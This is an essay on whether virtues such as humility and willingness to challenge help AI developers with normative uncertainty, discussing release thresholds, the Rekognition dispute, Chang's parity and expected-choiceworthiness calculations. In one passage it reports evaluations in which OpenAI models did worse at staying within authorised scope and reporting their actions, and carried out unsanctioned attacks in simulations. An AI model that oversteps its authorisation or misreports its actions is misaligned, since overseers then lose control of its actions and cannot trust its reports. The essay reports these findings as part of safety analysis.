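# Virtues for AI developers: whether trained character can handle normative uncertainty in safety work

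## What normative uncertainty is and what a virtue is

Virtue ethics is an approach to moral philosophy that begins with character, or what sort of person to be, rather than with rules to follow or outcomes to bring about. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to AI developers, meaning anyone who designs, trains, tests or releases AI systems, including managers. Developers often have to decide whether a system is safe enough when neither the evidence nor the rules settle the question, and these writers hold that deciding well then depends on character traits. Two traits matter most in the debate. Humility means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge and moral judgement, and acting on that recognition. Willingness to challenge means questioning a decision, a colleague or a superior when there is reason to, even at personal cost. Critics reply that character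 is too weak, too hard to train or impossible to hold to account, and that institutions must handle such decisions instead.

### A release decision

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a decision of this kind in 2026, before releasing Claude Fable 5.1. Its staff assess how much a new model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and compare the results with two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. In June, it had already described the CB-2 question for Claude Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment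 than for previous models".

Some of the team's uncertainty was factual. Test scores are a proxy for what a capable and malicious group would manage to do with the model over many months, which nobody can observe in advance. The team also did not know whether the safeguards would hold against such a group. Further tests and outside testers reduce this kind of uncertainty, though they may never eliminate it.

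Suppose, though, that testing had removed all uncertainty about the facts. The team knows that the release raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by one in a million, and knows just as exactly how much good the model would do for its ordinary users. It still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and whether it may impose the risk on people who will never use the model and were never asked. It has to weigh a tiny chance of very many deaths against a near-certain but small benefit to each user. The team cannot answer these questions by testing. If it cannot answer them at all, it is normatively uncertain, meaning that it does not know what it ought to do or value even though it knows the relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord draw the same distinction in *Moral Uncertainty*, where they observe that economists and philosophers have studied decisions under factual uncertainty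 extensively but have neglected decisions under moral uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how to weigh the interests of animals against those of humans.

Real release decisions mix the two, and a test score can hide the mixture. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions. CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, quoted the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The evaluations could rank the two models but could not determine how well a model must do to be released. The older model was also a doubtful standard for comparison. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*,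 pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had just found that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

A value question may not have an answer, though someone who is uncertain about it usually assumes that it does. Normative indeterminacy is the absence of any settled standard that would make one answer correct. For example, a model crosses the CB-2 threshold by "functionally replacing" rare experts. A team could have a complete record of what its model can do and still find that this phrase does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold, because nobody had such a case in mind when drafting it.

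The pair of terms comes from Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, who use them a little differently. For them, normative uncertainty concerns unknown features of an environment that an agent must learn in order to behave optimally. That makes it a learning problem with a right answer waiting at the end, which is narrower than the philosophers' sense: a person can be unsure what to value without there being anything in the environment to learn it from. They define indeterminacy as a lack of prior standards or of consensus. This is arguably too generous, since people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer. They disagreed about slavery for centuries, and few would now conclude that neither side was right. A dispute over whether a model is safe enough therefore shows that the parties share no standard, and leaves open whether one of them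 is correct. (Dobbe and colleagues have a further argument that some of these disputes are hard choices, in which the options are comparable but neither is better than, worse than or equal to the other.)

Under uncertainty, it makes sense for a developer to hedge and to keep looking for an answer by reading and consulting people who disagree. Under indeterminacy, there is no answer to find, so somebody has to set a standard, and the pressing question is who may set it and on whose behalf. Unfortunately, the two conditions feel much the same to the developer. Griffin, Green and Welie (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, interviewed 40 developers, one of whom recalled working under shifting advice about data on race. Earlier guidance discouraged companies from collecting such data unless a product needed it. Later guidance urged them to make sure that products performed equitably,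 which is hard to check without the data. The developer could not have determined from the guidance whether the earlier advice had been mistaken or one convention had simply replaced another.

Experiences like this seem to be common. Of the 40 developers, 27 remembered at least one occasion in the previous five years when they were not sure what the ethical thing to do was with a data set or a model. Griffin and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and spoke to people willing to discuss ethics, so the figure is not an estimate for all developers. It does show that the problem extends well beyond the few people who approve frontier models. Most of the cases were dilemmas. A smaller number were cases of ethical distress, in which the developer knew the right thing to do but someone or something prevented it. Better judgement would not have solved these cases, because the developer was not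 uncertain.

### What a virtue is

A virtue is a stable, acquired disposition to notice, care about and act well on what matters in a situation. Aristotle gives the classical account in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, from about 350 BCE. He argues that nature gives people the capacity for virtue and that they develop it through practice, becoming brave by doing brave acts much as they become builders by building. Bad practice also shapes character, just as building badly produces bad builders. On this account, a manager who approves one release after another without asking a question is learning to be careless.

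Aristotle defines virtue of character as "a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean". The mean lies between a fault of excess and a fault of deficiency, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. In a testing team, the corresponding faults might be objecting to every release whatever the results and never objecting to any. The right amount depends on the person and the occasion. Aristotle remarks that if ten pounds of food are too much for an athlete and two too little, the trainer will not automatically order six, which may be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Similarly, the mean may be silence in one release and a flat refusal to sign in another, rather than objecting about half the time. Some acts have no right amount. Aristotle's examples include theft and murder, and falsifying a test result presumably belongs with them.

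For Aristotle, the mean is set by the judgement of a person with practical wisdom (*phronesis*, often translated as prudence), rather than by arithmetic. Practical wisdom is the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for when values compete. Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* calls it "a true and reasoned state of capacity to act" with regard to human goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains the modern idea by contrasting a morally mature adult with a nice child. Both mean well, but the child often makes a mess of things because it doesn't know what would help or which feature of the situation matters most. Someone with good intentions but without this knowledge can be honest "to a fault". In a 2022 interview for the Carnegie Council, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, used terms closer to AI, describing practical wisdom as the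 ability to act well without "a map or a rulebook" for the situation.

If the right choice is the one a wise person would make, and a wise person is one who makes right choices, the definition is circular and helps a team with ambiguous results very little. The reply has to be that people can recognise good judgement by its record and the reasons behind it, without first having a formula for it. That seems true of good physicians. But the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that nobody has yet published a detailed specification of what practical wisdom involves, so anyone who proposes to train it or select for it has no such specification to work from.

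Unlike a rule, a virtue cannot be written down in full for someone else to follow. Aristotle says that particular cases fall under no "art or precept", and that people must work out what suits the occasion, as they do in medicine and navigation. But many defenders of rule-based ethics now accept that applying a rule reliably also takes practical wisdom, since someone has to see which features of the case matter.

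The difference between virtue and skill is sharper, and it matters more for AI. An expert who deliberately plants a flaw in a safety test is no less skilled for it, and is more skilled than a colleague who does so by accident. But understating a risk knowingly is a worse failure of virtue than understating it by mistake. Aristotle uses this reversal to argue that practical wisdom is a virtue and not an art. Skill can also be judged by its product. A well-designed evaluation is good whatever its designer's motives, whereas an act is fully honest only if the person chooses it for its own sake and from a settled character. Vallor similarly argues that a vicious person could be very good at deciding under uncertainty and analysing trade-offs, and use that ability to serve themselves. A company could therefore hire superb risk analysts and still lack what advocates of virtue are asking for.

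A virtue is also different from a feeling. Feelings such as fear come without choice, and Aristotle notes that people do not earn praise or blame merely for having them. A developer may feel uneasy the night before a release, and how they regularly respond to that unease is a matter of character.

Virtues are hard for outsiders to detect because they include a person's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry warns against attributing a virtue to someone from a single act, or even several similar acts, particularly when the reasons are unknown. For example, outsiders could not tell OpenAI's motive from its cancelled release alone. Jackson took the decision as a sign that the company was taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but expected others to call it a bid for attention from investors and the public.

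Virtue also comes in degrees, and full virtue is rare. Most fairly virtuous people have blind spots, and many do the right thing only by overcoming a wish to do otherwise, which philosophers call continence. This makes the proposal somewhat less demanding, since an engineer who reports a bad result reluctantly has still reported it. Lacking full virtue may matter only when the temptation to keep quiet grows stronger.

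### What makes a virtue professional

Aristotle wrote that "the virtue of a thing is relative to its proper work," and the same idea applies to occupations. A professional virtue is a disposition that helps a person serve the purpose of a role. Relentless suspicion, for example, is a good trait in someone who tests software for flaws but a tiresome one in a friend. Which traits are virtues in an AI developer therefore depends on the purpose of that role.

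Griffin and colleagues cite two codes of ethics that offer an answer. The Association for Computing Machinery's code gives computing professionals a special responsibility to provide "objective, credible evaluations", and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' code requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". None of the 40 interviewees had consulted a code about an ethical problem or said they would. They most often turned to a trusted colleague for help.

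Aristotle's own account of deliberation raises a deeper difficulty. He argues that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal, because that purpose is already settled. The welfare of the public is a much looser purpose, and people who want to release a model and people who want to withhold it can both appeal to it. Much normative uncertainty in AI concerns the ends themselves, which Aristotle's doctor takes for granted. One can answer that doctors also have to work out what healing means, for instance with a dying patient, and that practical wisdom covers this. The answer has some force, but it works best where a profession already has a shared understanding of its purpose, and AI development is young. Griffin and colleagues add a practical obstacle, which is that the industry's incentives put profits and prestige first.

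### Three separate claims

The first version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) proposed "the cultivation of related virtues by those responsible for development". A full defence of relying on character would have to establish three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two were true.

One claim is that safety work needs such traits. The release decisions above give this some initial support, since facts and thresholds didn't fully settle them and people had to judge the rest. An opponent could reply that sharper standards or a better method of calculation would remove the need for that judgment, or that whatever remains unsettled calls for a fair procedure rather than people of a particular character.

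Aristotle's views support both sides of the question of whether adults can cultivate these traits at work. He thought that the habits people form from their youth make "all the difference", which suggests that a company may struggle to train these traits in a 35-year-old engineer. Yet he also held that intellectual virtue, which includes practical wisdom, grows through teaching, experience and time, all of which adults can have. Situationism, the view that circumstances explain behaviour better than character does, raises a more radical doubt. *Virtues and vices* (Hurka, 2020) reports that some philosophers take situationism to show that virtue ethics assumes traits that do not exist, while others dispute the psychology or deny that it bears on their claims.

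Hardly any advocate makes the boldest claim, that the traits are enough without strong institutions. Dobbe and colleagues want channels for dissent alongside the virtues, and Vallor thinks that an ethics of individual virtue "doesn't cut it" for problems that affect the whole planet. But when a company alone decides what to release, the public is depending on something close to that claim. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Jackson's objection to OpenAI's earlier decision applies here too. The decision may be right, but a competitor with the same incentives may make a different one. Griffin and colleagues describe another obstacle that would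 remain even if every developer had an excellent character. Dozens or hundreds of people may each build a piece of a system without any of them seeing the whole.

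## Why safety decisions in AI development can lack a right answer

Dobbe and colleagues argue that some AI safety questions have no correct answer. Their paper has two versions that differ considerably. The first bases this argument on a dispute over face recognition in which the two sides agreed on most of the facts but not on whether the system was safe.

### The dispute over Rekognition

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sells through its cloud business. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, describes the method. The ACLU built a searchable database of 25,000 public arrest photos and ran photos of every member of Congress against it, leaving the match settings at Amazon's defaults. The software wrongly matched 28 members with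 people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of those members were people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. By rough arithmetic, the software misidentified about one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the rest. The whole test cost $12.33. (Dobbe and colleagues write that the ACLU used the arrest photos to train Rekognition, but the photos were only the database that the finished product searched.)

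Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition scores how alike two faces are and reports only the pairs that score above a threshold. Wood (2018) wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* that the default of 80% suited general uses, but that police should set 99% and treat any match as one input among others. The ACLU of Northern California responded that Amazon's figure had gone from 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours.

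Part of this dispute was factual, since someone could have rerun the test at 99% and counted the false matches. But a higher threshold also discards correct matches. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined* reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, set no threshold. One of the office's slides showed a correct identification that had scored 96.03%, which Amazon's recommended setting might have removed. The office said that its investigators treated results as leads and could not act on them alone. Testing cannot determine how many missed suspects would justify sending the police to one innocent person's door.

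Dobbe and colleagues find three meanings of "safe" in this dispute. The first is protection from harm. Amazon considered people protected if the system performed as the company had agreed with its customers, at the settings it recommended. The ACLU wanted protection for the public, including people who had never agreed to anything, and did not accept that someone might correct a false match afterwards as enough. The second is robustness, or holding up in adverse conditions, which raises the question of who has to adapt. Engineers could refine the tool until a city can trust it, or officials could reform their procedures to prepare for it, and each answer puts the blame for a failure on different people. The third is resiliency, which requires a standard of normal operation for detecting faults. Some critics reject any such standard for face recognition. Dobbe and colleagues cite Luke Stark,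 who argued that ranking faces at scale pushes any institution towards discrimination. If so, making the system more accurate does not make it safer.

The example is a little less open than they suggest, because both sides accepted that 80% was wrong for police work. The two sides disagreed about who had to keep police from using it. Amazon's position on this was weak, since a spokesperson told Gizmodo that a police client who ignored the 99% advice was not using the product irresponsibly. In June 2020 Amazon paused sales of the technology to police, and the ACLU (2021) reported that the company had extended the pause indefinitely.

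The question of responsibility has come up again since. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* summarises leaked documents about a military department's use of the tool in 2024. The documents do not establish what thresholds or human review applied, and Amazon's cloud business said it could not see customers' workloads. Human review can also fail as a safeguard. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes wrongful arrests to officers who treated a candidate match as probable cause rather than only a lead to investigate.

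### Three readings of a vague standard

Dobbe and colleagues see vagueness as the underlying problem. In the classic example, a heap of sand loses one grain at a time, and it is unclear when it stops being a heap. "Safe enough for police use" seems to have a similarly unclear threshold. Their 2021 version sets out three philosophical readings of such cases and pairs each with a habit of AI research.

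Epistemicism holds that there is a sharp boundary, even if nobody knows where it lies. On this view, one threshold is right, and more information would help to find it. Dobbe and colleagues classify MacAskill's theory of moral uncertainty as epistemicist, along with preference learning, a technique in which a system infers people's values from their behaviour. They object that behavioural data may be too sparse to learn from, and that collecting it may amount to surveillance.

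On a second reading, ontic incomparabilism, the world itself contains no such boundary, and no single scheme could rank all human values. Someone who thinks this about wrongful stops and unsolved crimes has no basis for trading one against the other. People who take this view typically respond with refusal, as when campaigners call for a ban. Dobbe and colleagues have some sympathy with this response, but doubt that refusal alone shows what a fairer arrangement would look like.

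According to semantic indeterminism, a community's usage sets the boundary of a word like "safe", so police officers and civil rights lawyers may use it differently without either being mistaken. Fairness researchers have responded by writing definitions, which companies then build into tools. Dobbe and colleagues object that this approach passes the original disagreement on to designers or to the people affected.

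The three readings are helpful, but they match the research communities only loosely. The first version uses a remark by Mark Zuckerberg about a possible mathematical law of human relationships to illustrate semantic indeterminism. The second uses it to illustrate epistemicism, which fits better. An engineer can also use preference learning because it works tolerably well, without believing in hidden boundaries.

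The two versions also use "normative uncertainty" differently. The first uses it for the entire problem, including cases with no answer. The second limits it to learning problems, but then quotes MacAskill, who uses it in the philosophers' wider sense.

### Options on a par

Dobbe and colleagues prefer a fourth position, taken from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks a choice can stay hard even with full information. Many people assume instead that one option in a hard choice must be better and the chooser cannot tell which. Chang once assumed this too, and Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, recalls choosing law over philosophy because it was the safest option. Chang now thinks that this way of choosing rests on a mistake.

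The argument for this is in Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017). Suppose that someone tastes a slice of apple pie and a bowl of lemon sorbet and judges that neither is tastier. One might conclude that they are equally tasty. But if two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other. Now add whipped cream to the pie. It tastes better than it did, and yet the taster may still judge that it is no better than the sorbet. In that case the plain pie and the sorbet were never equal. Writing A for the pie, A+ for the improved pie and B for the sorbet, the argument runs:

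1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, then A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third step. So they are not equally good.

This leaves open whether the two can be compared at all. Chang argues that they can, because options can be "on a par", meaning that the difference in value between them has a size but favours neither. The difference has both a size and a direction when one option is better, and neither when the options are equal. Options can be on a par when they are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value. A thimbleful of sorbet is not on a par with a generous slice of pie, because the pie is plainly better.

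A team might face a similar choice between a strict match threshold, which misses more suspects, and a looser one with a compulsory second check, which exposes more innocent people to scrutiny. If a slightly better second check would not settle the choice, the two options were not equally good.

The first version of Dobbe and colleagues' paper illustrates Chang's idea with a dieter who chooses between a banana and a doughnut. This is a poor example because the banana is clearly better once the goal is to lose weight, so the choice isn't hard. The example does show that people can compare options that are incommensurable, meaning that they share no unit of measurement, but Chang treats that as a separate point. One of two incommensurable options may still be clearly better.

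Applying the argument to safety raises a more serious difficulty. Chang's clearest cases concern matters on which the chooser has authority, such as what tastes good to them right now. For other choices, Chang relies on "practical certainty", meaning enough confidence to act on given the stakes, and concedes that this is harder to reach as the stakes rise. Developers have no special authority over what is safe for other people, and the stakes of their decisions can be very high. A team that believes its options are on a par will therefore often be unable to rule out that one is better and the difference has gone unnoticed. If so, it should keep investigating, and the case for the cautious option is stronger than it was in Chang's choice of career.

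Chang also argues that hard choices are not cases of vagueness. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the question by stipulation. *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* contrasts this with a choice between careers in investment banking and interior design, where declaring banking the better career would not resolve which one is better. The same seems true of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for weapons risk. The company could stipulate what "functionally replacing" an expert means, which would settle whether a model had crossed the threshold, but not whether the threshold was in the right place.

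Someone may reasonably swap pie with cream for sorbet, and later swap the sorbet for plain pie, because the two desserts in each swap are on a par. They then have something worse than they started with. Chang thinks this is rationally permissible in hard cases but not in cases of vagueness. A company that releases one model after another could similarly defend every change to its safeguards and still finish with a set that is worse than the first. Comparing each release only with the previous one would not reveal the problem.

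Chang acknowledges that most philosophers who write on the subject disagree and explain hard cases by indeterminacy, usually vagueness. Dobbe and colleagues could perhaps stay neutral, because on either account the existing reasons do not single out one option. If the problem is only vagueness, any reasonable stipulation will do, but Chang thinks the chooser can do something more when the options are on a par.

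Most reasons are "given", in that they come from facts outside the chooser's will. Chang holds that when given reasons leave the options on a par, a person can create a "will-based" reason to choose one by committing to some feature of it, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy. Given reasons limit what commitment can do, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. A person may also drift, taking the path of least resistance without committing to any feature of it. Chang regards drifting as rational too, so one cannot use this theory to show that developers ought to commit. A default setting that nobody on a team has thought about looks rather like drift, and explaining what is wrong with it would require another argument, for instance about what the team owes the public.

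### Dissent as a way of learning

Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson for a way of identifying hard choices. Anderson treats democracy as a way of pooling knowledge that is spread across many people in different situations. Voting alone does this badly, so citizens must also be able to discuss a policy, object to it, and hold officials to account when it goes wrong, so that the community can learn from its mistakes. In Anderson's case study, community forestry groups in South Asia became worse at solving problems because they suppressed women's participation.

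On this view, dissent is useful even after a majority has decided. Anderson, in a passage quoted in the 2021 version, says that dissent makes decision-making deliberative, "undertaken in an experimental spirit", when it would otherwise be "simply imposed". In AI, for example, a complaint about Rekognition is evidence of how the system affects people its designers did not have in mind. Dobbe and colleagues therefore define dissent as feedback that differs from what a system's developers have received before and challenges the basis on which they agreed its specification.

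Anderson's argument seems to fit uncertainty better than indeterminacy. A dissenter may reveal a hidden fault that makes a policy worse than everyone thought, but there is no such fault to reveal when two policies really are on a par. Anderson's account belongs to the pragmatist tradition of John Dewey, which offers one reply. In that tradition, a decision succeeds if people remain satisfied with its practical results on reflection, rather than if it matches some independent standard, and only the people who live with the results can report whether they are satisfied.

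*Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* offers some support for this, observing that theories of democracy built around correct outcomes tend to treat persisting dissent as a sign that somebody is in error. That is a bad assumption about hard choices. If the strict and loose thresholds are on a par, a minority that still prefers the one the team rejected has not misunderstood anything, and the team has no grounds for dismissing it as ignorant. A dissent channel is also a good way to find out whether the options were on a par, since someone who knows more about the consequences may show that one of them is worse.

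### The stages and their dilemmas

The first version divides development into design, training and deployment. The second adds an earlier stage, in which people decide what the system is for, and renames the others. Each stage has a dilemma and a disposition meant to help with it.

| Stage, with its 2021 name | Dilemma | First version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding the purpose (sociotechnical specification) | inclusion or resolution | stage absent | solidarity |
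| Design (featurization) | what the model should represent | context discernment | context discernment |
| Training (optimization) | verification or validation | team consensus | stewardship |
| Deployment (integration) | exit or voice | public accountability | public accountability |

At the first of these stages, developers have to involve enough people for the result to be legitimate while still arriving at requirements that someone can build. Solidarity means resolving at the start only what would otherwise stop the system from working, and leaving other questions for the people affected to judge. It does not mean that developers should assume everyone shares their interests.

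During design, a team decides what the system can take into account. It might build limits into Rekognition, or let the algorithm use whatever signals make it most accurate. If the team leaves out too much, the system cannot represent something that people care about, but including the wrong things may fix in code a question that people would rather have debated. Context discernment is the ability to rule out a feature that works technically but is inappropriate in the setting. Dobbe and colleagues add that if dissent persists, the team should still be free not to build the system.

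In the training stage, both versions of the paper swap the standard slogans for verification and validation, which could confuse an engineer. Verification normally means checking that the team built the system right, so that it meets its specification. Validation means checking that the team built the right system, so that it serves its users' needs in practice. The 2021 version describes the two activities more or less correctly but still reverses the slogans and lists users' needs under verification.

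The argument still holds after the correction. Amazon could say that Rekognition was verified, since it worked as specified at the recommended setting, while the ACLU's test raised doubts about validation. A team with limited time has to divide it between verification and validation. In the first version, the team should decide how by consensus, which it reaches by "forcing agreement among system engineers". The second version replaces consensus with stewardship, under which engineers take the limits of their tools seriously and focus their effort where the people affected feel the most urgent need.

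The dilemma at deployment is between exit and voice, terms that come from the economist Albert Hirschman. People who dislike a service can leave it (exit) or stay and object (voice). Dobbe and colleagues want both to be possible, and suggest that a company might let vulnerable groups opt out of a publicly run face recognition system. It is hard to see how this would work for police searches, because suspects would opt out too. In the cases that matter most, people therefore have to rely mainly on voice, and a vendor that can't see what its customers do with its system is badly placed to give the people in their photographs a way to object.

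The first version's abstract refers to "virtues", but the main text offers a mixed set. Public accountability is mainly a relation between an institution and the public. Team consensus is a state of a group, and forcing it could easily make people less willing to raise the objections a safety team needs. Context discernment comes closest to practical wisdom, but Dobbe and colleagues explain it with a quotation about a craftsman's skill, which can be deliberately misused. The second version uses the term "sociotechnical judgment", which is more accurate. Stewardship involves some humility because it includes attention to the limits of one's methods. Neither version explains what would make any of these a stable character trait, or how anyone would recognise a developer who had it.

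### From one chooser to many

Chang writes about one person making choices about their own life. The 2021 version briefly acknowledges this, saying that it reinterprets parity for a setting with many stakeholders, which makes hard choices "inherently political". This change is larger than the brief acknowledgement suggests.

A disagreement within a group may not be a case of parity. The ACLU thought that police should not be using Rekognition, and Amazon thought that police could use it well. Each had a definite ranking that conflicted with the other's, and one of them may have been wrong. A team that called every such conflict a hard choice would be giving itself an excuse not to find out whether one side was wrong.

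Will-based reasons also raise the problem of whose will counts. A person who commits to philosophy bears most of the consequences if it goes badly. If Amazon commits to helping the police solve crimes, that may give Amazon a reason, but it is not obvious why it should give a reason to someone the software has mistaken for a suspect. Chang describes commitments as "solo activities of the will", which need no recognition from anyone and which the person can undo the next moment. The 2021 version defines a commitment as a pledge that developers make to stakeholders. In Chang's terms that is a promise, which depends on someone else taking it up. A promise is worth more to the public because a company cannot undo it at will, but Chang's theory does not account for its force.

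Groups do sometimes make a choice together. Dobbe and colleagues mention that several American cities had banned their own agencies from using face recognition. Unlike a software vendor, a city council has at least some standing to commit its residents to a decision, because they can vote it out. This seems to settle whose will counts, but only by giving the decision to a body that residents can hold accountable.

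### Developers or channels

Dobbe and colleagues also moved in this direction. In their 2021 abstract, they no longer mention the virtues and instead promise to motivate "the creation of stakeholder feedback channels". In the text, they warn that a focus on the developer alone is "too narrow", because developers are also subject to other people's power, and they call for democratic oversight with "teeth". A reader might conclude that good feedback channels would be enough and developers' character hardly matters.

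The Rekognition case counts against relying only on channels for raising objections. According to Snow, by July 2018 Amazon's own employees and shareholders, nearly 70 civil rights groups, more than 400 academics and over 150,000 members of the public had asked the company to stop supplying face recognition to the government. But nobody with the power to act on these objections had to answer them. Amazon took almost two more years to pause its sales to police, and did so during nationwide protests against police violence.

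Better character might have helped in two places. The first was in recognising that an 80% default was a decision about people as well as a technical setting, ideally before outsiders discovered this at a cost of $12.33. The second was in interpreting the objections once they arrived, a task the 2021 version assigns to its four forms of judgement. Interpretation is needed because a channel can deliver 150,000 complaints without showing which reveal a fault and which express a preference between options on a par.

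This shows that judgement is needed, but not that developers must be virtuous. In a compulsory review, teams could identify who would bear the harm from each default's errors, and an outside board could interpret the complaints. Dobbe and colleagues do not compare these alternatives. They present their framework as conceptual and preliminary, and have not tested whether teams that use it make better decisions. They argue most convincingly for the narrower point that a developer who treats a contested threshold as purely technical has made a choice for other people without noticing.

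## What judgement adds to rules and calculations

A team that does not know which moral view is right could try to calculate what to do, and its members' character would then matter much less. MacAskill and colleagues defend the best-developed method for this, which they call maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and it differs from one moral view to another. The team also has a credence in each view, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The expected choiceworthiness of an option x is its average score, weighted by credence:

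EC(x) = p₁ × c₁(x) + p₂ × c₂(x) + … + pₙ × cₙ(x)

Here pᵢ is the credence in view i, and cᵢ(x) is the score of option x under that view. The team should choose the option with the highest total. Decision theorists already treat uncertainty about facts in much the same way. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of seatbelts, which people wear even though they probably won't crash, because a crash would be so bad.

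### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a team can release a model now, release it in stages (starting with a few vetted customers) or withhold it. The team knows the facts but is unsure which of two moral views is right. On view A, only the total benefit minus the total harm matters. On view B, imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it is a serious wrong.

| Option | View A (credence 0.6) | View B (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
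|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Staged release | 6 | −2 | 2.8 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staged release has the highest expected score, 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−2) = 2.8. It is not the best option on either view, but it keeps more than half of the benefit on view A and avoids nine-tenths of the wrong on view B. A team that followed only the more likely view would release now, which has the lowest expected score of the three options.

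MacAskill and colleagues think that following the likeliest view is a mistake, both because it ignores how much is at stake and because dividing a view in two can change the verdict. Suppose the team realises that view A is really two views, which differ on a point irrelevant to this release and deserve a credence of 0.3 each. View B is now the likeliest at 0.4, so under this rule the team should withhold the model, even though it has learned nothing relevant to the decision. The expected scores stay the same. Johan Gustafsson once defended following the likeliest view but has since given it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, he did so because it can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse, on every view they take seriously, than an available alternative.

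MacAskill and colleagues also argue directly for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike. They imagine Sophie, who would never eat an animal that is a person in the morally relevant sense, but who is unsure whether chickens are. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding what to have for dinner. Developers deciding on a release often can't tell whether their doubt is factual or moral either.

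### The exchange rate between moral views

The calculation treated a point on view A's scale as equal to a point on view B's, but nothing in either view supports this. Multiplying all of view B's scores by the same positive number changes neither the ranking of the options nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The scores −200, −20 and 0 therefore represent view B just as well as −20, −2 and 0.

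If the team multiplies view B's scores by k, the expected values become 6 − 8k for releasing now, 3.6 − 0.8k for staged release and 0 for withholding. Releasing now has the highest expected value if k is below 1/3, staged release if k is between 1/3 and 4.5, and withholding if k is above 4.5. The multiplier k represents how much is at stake if view B is right, compared with view A, and the team can get any of the three answers by choosing it. Makins calls this the Scale Problem, and concludes that a method gives no guidance if its result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

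MacAskill and colleagues show that a case on which two moral views agree may not fix the exchange rate between them. They compare utilitarianism, which counts every year of life equally, with a form of prioritarianism, which gives more weight to people who have had less. In their example, the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length in years. Giving nine more years to someone aged 16 is worth 9 to a utilitarian and 1 to a prioritarian (√25 − √16). Giving nine more years to someone aged 64 is still worth 9 to a utilitarian but only about 0.54 to a prioritarian (√73 − √64). The younger person's case implies a rate of 9 to 1 and the older person's a rate of about 17 to 1, so there is no single rate.

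For views that cannot be compared, they propose giving each an "equal say" by rescaling the scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. For the three options above, this makes k about 0.46, and staged release wins. An earlier proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart equalises the gap between the best and worst options, which makes k 0.5 and gives the same result. But under both methods, adding an option that the team would never choose can change its decision. Suppose the fourth option is to publish the model without any safeguards, and it scores 5 on view A and −200 on view B. Both methods then shrink view B's scores so much that releasing now wins.

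The team could avoid this by rescaling over all possible options rather than only the ones on its list. But there are infinitely many, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty notes that there may be no principled way to decide how much each should count.

Makins's solution is for the person deciding to ask how much they would want an option if a moral view were true, rather than how much value the view assigns to it. All the numbers then measure one person's desires, so they share a scale. The method also works for views that provide no scores, such as the Ten Commandments. But Makins accepts that people who care less about morality will put in different numbers, and that this does not make them irrational, even if others criticise them. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch could suppose that view B is true, still want to release now, and calculate accordingly.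 The answer is then only as good as what the person calculating cares about, which is close to what advocates of virtue were claiming.

### Credences, options and decision rules

The team also has to choose its credences, but in this example they needn't be precise. With k at 1, staged release wins for any credence in view A between 25% and about 82%, so colleagues who put it at 40% and 75% can plan the release without settling their disagreement. An advantage of calculating is that it shows which disagreements matter. Nobody has to know k exactly either, since the highest value at which staged release wins is more than thirteen times the lowest. Someone still has to judge whether the reasonable values lie inside these ranges, and people who want to release have a motive for finding view A convincing.

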